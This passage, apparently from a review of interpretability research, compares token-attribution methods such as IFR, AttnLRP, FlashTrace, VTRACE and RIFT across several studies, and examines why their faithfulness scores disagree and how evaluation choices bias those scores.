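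A random ranking should have a total near zero, because deleting a random 30 per cent of the words leaves the same amount of text as keeping a random 70 per cent. But on very short prompts, it scored about 8. This is probably because the recovery curve includes the complete prompt and the disruption curve doesn't, which adds 100/12, or about 8 points, for a twelve-token prompt.

Rank correlation does not require a cumulative curve. Jin and colleagues replace one token at a time, measure how much the output changes, and compare the ranking of tokens by this change with their ranking by attribution score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

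### Worse than random in one study

Jantsch and colleagues tested their method (LTP) and nine other rankings on three kinds of text. Known 1000 contains short factual statements that the model completes from memory. In SQuAD, the prompt includes a paragraph that contains the answer. In IMDb, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. The table gives the total scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

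| Ranking | Backward pass | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention in the last layer | No | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Average attention | No | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | No | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| IFR | No | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| DePass | No | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Gradient | Yes | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
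| Integrated gradients | Yes | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| LTP | Yes | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

IFR did worse than random on Known 1000 and IMDb, and much worse than integrated gradients on all three data sets. On Known 1000, it did worse than random in all five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, though by only two points in the largest.

Still, the table gives little evidence that forward-only methods are less precise in general. Average attention, which uses only the attention weights from the last token of the prompt, beat integrated gradients on all three data sets and came within 2.4 points of LTP on SQuAD. Average attention has no output grounding, because it would give the same ranking for any other answer at that position. Plain gradients have output grounding but did worse than random on SQuAD.

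The SQuAD score for integrated gradients also varied widely between models: 61.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, 47.31 in Mistral-7B and 8.60 in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-4B, IFR scored 22.72 and average attention scored 79.86, so the poor result for integrated gradients was not due to an unusually difficult test.

IFR's two component scores on IMDb are odd because the model kept more of its original probability with IFR's ranking than with a random one in both tests. When Jantsch and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words, the model kept an average of 91.6 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for random words. When they kept only the highest-ranked words, the figures were 91.1 and 85.9 per cent. A ranking that mostly follows position could produce this pattern, because deleting words in that order would remove continuous stretches of the review and leave the rest readable, while random deletion puts gaps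 in every sentence. Attention rollout, which does follow position, shows the same pattern on this data set, but Jantsch and colleagues do not report how closely IFR's scores followed position.

### Level with AttnLRP, or well ahead

Pan and colleagues found the opposite when they compared IFR with AttnLRP, which uses a backward pass and ties its scores to the output. IFR had better RISE and MAS scores on all eleven of the needle, variable-tracking and HotpotQA tasks from the previous section. It also did better on MATH and MoreHopQA, two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. The results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model in which IFR had failed in the other study. Its RISE score there averaged 0.206 on the long-text tasks, compared with 0.398 for AttnLRP.

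Yuan and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods. They used models that answer questions about images, and tested each ranking both on image tokens alone and on image and text tokens together. The table shows deletion scores from both studies, where lower is better. The last four rows are for joint rankings of image and text tokens.

| Study | Test | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
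|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Needles, 2 keys | 0.075 | 0.196 | 0.068 |
| | Variables, 4 hops | 0.102 | 0.324 | 0.110 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.074 | 0.155 | 0.033 |
| | MATH | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.348 |
| | MoreHopQA | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.128 |
| Yuan and colleagues | MMStar | 0.222 | 0.219 | 0.204 |
| | MathVista | 0.269 | 0.274 | 0.241 |
| | MMMU | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.178 |
| | MathVerse | 0.283 | 0.274 | 0.241 |

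Across six image benchmarks, AttnLRP beat IFR in 20 of 24 comparisons, by at most 0.03. FlashTrace, which is forward-only like IFR, beat AttnLRP in joint rankings on all four benchmarks in the table. On image tokens alone, AttnLRP was slightly ahead of FlashTrace on MMStar.

The six methods that Pan and colleagues tested on MATH all scored between 0.348 and 0.388, too close together to show much. A short maths problem may have few words the model can do without, so even a very good ranking might gain little.

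The variable-tracking row shows that a good deletion score doesn't require finding the planted evidence. IFR's deletion score was slightly better than FlashTrace's, although IFR had only 25.3 per cent of the planted tokens in its top tenth and FlashTrace had 75.5 per cent. Deleting the question or the instructions can ruin the response just as quickly as deleting the evidence, because the response also depends on them, but this doesn't help a reader find the source of an answer.

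VTRACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues that adds up paths of every length, had the best scores on all six benchmarks. For joint rankings, it also corrects for a tendency of these methods to rank text above images. It masks all the image tokens, then all the text tokens, then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ are the three falls, the image's share of the credit is

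$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\right)$$

and the text gets the rest of $D_{IT}$. If the falls are 30, 60 and 80, for example, the image gets 25 and the text 55. VTRACE then multiplies all the image scores by the same number, so that the image has 25/80 of the total.

This correction needs extra runs of the model and ties the scores to the response, so VTRACE is not strictly forward-only in joint rankings. But the correction multiplies every image score by the same number, which doesn't change their order. In the image-only tests, VTRACE's ranking came from a single forward pass and didn't use the unembedding matrix, yet it beat AttnLRP on all six benchmarks. On MMStar, the deletion scores were 0.352 for VTRACE and 0.384 for AttnLRP. This is evidence that a method can do well in deletion tests without output grounding.

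Removing indirect paths lowered VTRACE's joint insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the correction lowered it only to 0.602. AttnLRP's scores were lower, but it had no comparable way to trace the answer back through generated text, and a gradient method that did might have done as well. The benefit of tracing back depends on the test. On MoreHopQA, the recursive hop barely changed FlashTrace's RISE score, which was 0.127 without it and 0.128 with it.

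### RIFT and single-token replacement

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT, which scores a token by its strongest single path of attention to the answer. They used 576 prompts, in nine sets of 64, and four models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 448 of the prompts, the model had to look up a letter in a list, mixed with ordinary prose, of made-up records such as "river: M". The other 128 were SQuAD questions with one-word answers.

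For each prompt, they scored twelve tokens, including the words of the relevant record, words from other records and filler. They replaced each token with another of the same kind, such as one key word with an unused key word, and measured the change in the answer's lead over a letter that was not a value in any record. For SQuAD, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability instead. They did this twice for each token, with different random replacements, and averaged the sizes of the two changes.

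The researchers fixed the code, the sample sizes and the success criterion before measuring any of these effects. RIFT had to beat attention rollout, attention flow and simple closeness to the answer in every set, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero. It passed all 27 comparisons. The table gives the average correlations for each task.

| Task | Prompts | Agreement of two replacements | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow |
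|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Follow two records | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Give the first of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Over the nine sets, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and its lead over rollout from 0.23 to 0.50. The agreement column shows how noisy the target is. The effects of two replacements of the same token correlate only moderately, at 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77 to 96 per cent of that agreement.

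Much of this success comes from distinguishing relevant records from irrelevant ones. On the made-up prompts, simply marking the words in the relevant records gave a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although their effects were small and hard to measure. RIFT did better on SQuAD, where it beat a marker for the answer and the words shared with the question, and its correlation among the other words was above 0.4. It also ranked the answer word first in 115 of the 128 prompts.

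Gradient times input had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 on the made-up prompts. Jin and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and they did not run it on SQuAD or include integrated gradients, AttnLRP or IFR. A forward-only score can therefore predict replacement effects better than a simple gradient, which is known to fail when the output is saturated, but RIFT might not beat a stronger gradient method.

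The ranking of methods also depended on how a token's influence was measured. Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on the made-up prompts, using two gradient-based measures instead of replacing tokens. RIFT still led in most sets, but rollout matched or beat it in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

The prompts had at most 307 tokens, and each answer was a single token. Relevant words made up a much larger share of the twelve scored tokens than they would of a normal document. In a document of 10,000 tokens, RIFT would have to pick out the same few words from thousands of others, any of which might happen to receive strong attention.

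### Why the results for IFR conflict

The studies compared IFR with different gradient methods. Jantsch and colleagues used integrated gradients but not AttnLRP. Pan and colleagues used AttnLRP and could not evaluate integrated gradients, which ran out of memory on most samples. IFR could therefore be worse than integrated gradients and better than AttnLRP without the two studies contradicting each other, but that would not explain why it did worse than random.

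A more likely reason is how each study turned IFR's graph of connections into token scores. Pan et al. and Yuan et al. both treat IFR as a measure of direct contributions to the target. The FlashTrace paper's appendix describes the IFR baseline as equivalent to running FlashTrace on one target token at a time and averaging the results.

Jantsch and colleagues don't specify the conversion in their descriptions of the baselines and experiments. If they multiplied the importances down through the layers, as ALTI does, IFR would have inherited rollout's tendency to favour early tokens. Some of their results fit this explanation. On SQuAD in Qwen3-4B, IFR and rollout had nearly the same disruption scores (43.74 and 43.81) and recovery scores (66.46 and 66.12). Average attention, a direct score, did more than three times as well in total as either in the same test. IFR and rollout were further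 apart in Llama-3.1-8B, where rollout scored 28.85 on SQuAD and IFR scored 12.35.

IFR also did better in that study at ranking attention heads and neurons, which doesn't require tracing all the way to the words. When Jantsch and colleagues disabled or restored components of Llama-3.1-8B, IFR's total on Known 1000 was 34.40, compared with 7.78 for random and 81.39 for a gradient-based estimate of patching. The conversion may explain why IFR did worse than random on words, but IFR also scored far below the gradient-based estimate on components. Checking this would require applying both conversions to the same prompts, which none of these researchers report doing.

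The choice of target has a large effect on the score. On HotpotQA, with the same model and texts, FlashTrace had a RISE score of 0.033 when it explained the whole answer and 0.214 when it explained only the last token.

Pan and colleagues had IFR and AttnLRP explain only the final answer, but their deletion test also measured the probability of the written reasoning. This mismatch may have put AttnLRP at a disadvantage. A score with output grounding is specific to the tokens it explains, so the mismatch could affect it more than it affects a score that depends less on the target. Yuan and colleagues had each method explain the complete response, which was also what they tested, and AttnLRP's large deficit disappeared. But they also used different models and inputs, so we can't be sure that the target made the difference.

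Testing a whole response also gives the final answer very little weight. Yuan and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If one answer token in a 200-token response becomes a hundred times less likely and the others don't change, the mean falls by only about 2 per cent. The test mainly measures whether the highlighted words support the whole response, so a method that found exactly the words the answer depends on could still get a poor score.

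Attribution is harder when the evidence is spread out. On IMDb, where many words contribute to the verdict, every method except LTP scored below 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. But spread-out evidence doesn't explain IFR's poor scores, because IFR also did badly on SQuAD, where the evidence is usually in one place. Output grounding isn't enough to deal with spread-out evidence. DePass applies the answer's direction after the last layer, yet it had the worst IMDb score. LTP did well even when Jantsch and colleagues switched off the query, key and gate paths, which makes it more like DePass. It scored 27.44, compared with 38.26 with all paths on. (Both figures come from a separate experiment, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.) One remaining difference is how the two methods divide a neuron's output among the words that influenced it, which may account for part of the gap between them.

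Zeroing a word also differs from replacing it. A zeroed embedding is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the probability may fall because the input is strange. A replacement keeps the sentence looking normal but adds new information, such as a rival name. Zeroing may also favour integrated gradients, which usually measures the change from a baseline of zero embeddings. To address the concern about unnatural inputs, Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP's scores for 1,024 attention heads with the effects of activation patching and found a correlation of 0.80. That supports LTP's scores for heads but does not test IFR's ranking of words. The studies that used zeroing and same-kind replacement had one model in common, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but tested it on different tasks, so it is still unclear how much the choice between zeroing and replacement matters.

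The researchers also had a stake in some of the results. LTP, FlashTrace, VTRACE and RIFT each did best in most or all of the tests in the study that introduced them. Researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own method and may spend less time adjusting the others. Jin and colleagues' advance plan reduces this problem for the three baselines it covered. The problem is also smaller when researchers compare two rivals of their own method, but FlashTrace builds on IFR, so Pan and colleagues probably understood IFR better than AttnLRP.

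None of these tests checks whether a method gives the same scores for every possible answer, which is the main consequence of lacking output grounding. Each prompt has only one target, so a method can get a perfect score without distinguishing between targets. A suitable test would use two answers at the same position. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it could measure how replacing each word changes the logit of "Mary" and, separately, the logit of "John". If the two orders of importance differ, IFR and RIFT must get at least one of them wrong, because they give the same scores for both answers.

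### When higher scores look more faithful

An attribution method can score well on a reasonable measure for reasons other than a good ranking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports this problem in two measures that use the scores as probabilities instead of ranks. If a token has a score of 0.9, the *sufficiency* test keeps it with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. The *comprehensiveness* test removes it with probability 0.9. Both then measure how much the model's next-token distribution has changed.

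Let $H_s$ be the distance it moves when words are kept according to their scores, and $H_0$ the distance when every word is zeroed. The sufficiency score is

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{H_0 - H_s}{H_0}\right)$$

The sufficiency score is 1 if the remaining words reproduce the original distribution exactly. The test is flawed because it keeps more words for a method that assigns higher scores. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the words identically, but the test keeps 1.02 words on average for the first and 1.6 for the second. The second will probably look more faithful just because the model receives more of the text. It will probably also do better on comprehensiveness, because that test removes more words for it.

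Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. With a target of 0.255, the first method needs a power of 1 and the second a power of 2. Squaring the second set of scores gives the first set exactly, so the two methods now get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0 to 1 and use the area under the resulting curve.

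Even with this correction, the best method depended on the test. The paper's own gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness removes words and sufficiency keeps them, so they measure different things. If the input states a fact twice, keeping either copy is enough, but removing only one may have no effect.

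RISE, disruption and recovery don't have the flaw that Huang and Chan identified, because they delete the same number of tokens for every method. But MAS depends on the sizes of the attribution scores, and this can reverse a comparison. On needle tasks with two keys, FlashTrace had a better RISE score than IFR (0.068 versus 0.075) but a worse MAS score (0.163 versus 0.140). The same reversal occurred with four keys and with four values.

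Huang and Chan also propose running each test in two ways. In one, the model recalculates its attention weights after the input changes. In the other, the weights stay as they were in the original run, so only the content that attention copies can change. The difference matters for words that redirect attention, such as the repeated "John" in the earlier example, which moved a head's attention towards "Mary". With frozen weights, deleting the repeated "John" would leave that attention in place, so the test would not penalize a method that gave the word no credit for moving it. With recalculated weights, the attention could move back, which would show that the method had missed part of the word's effect.
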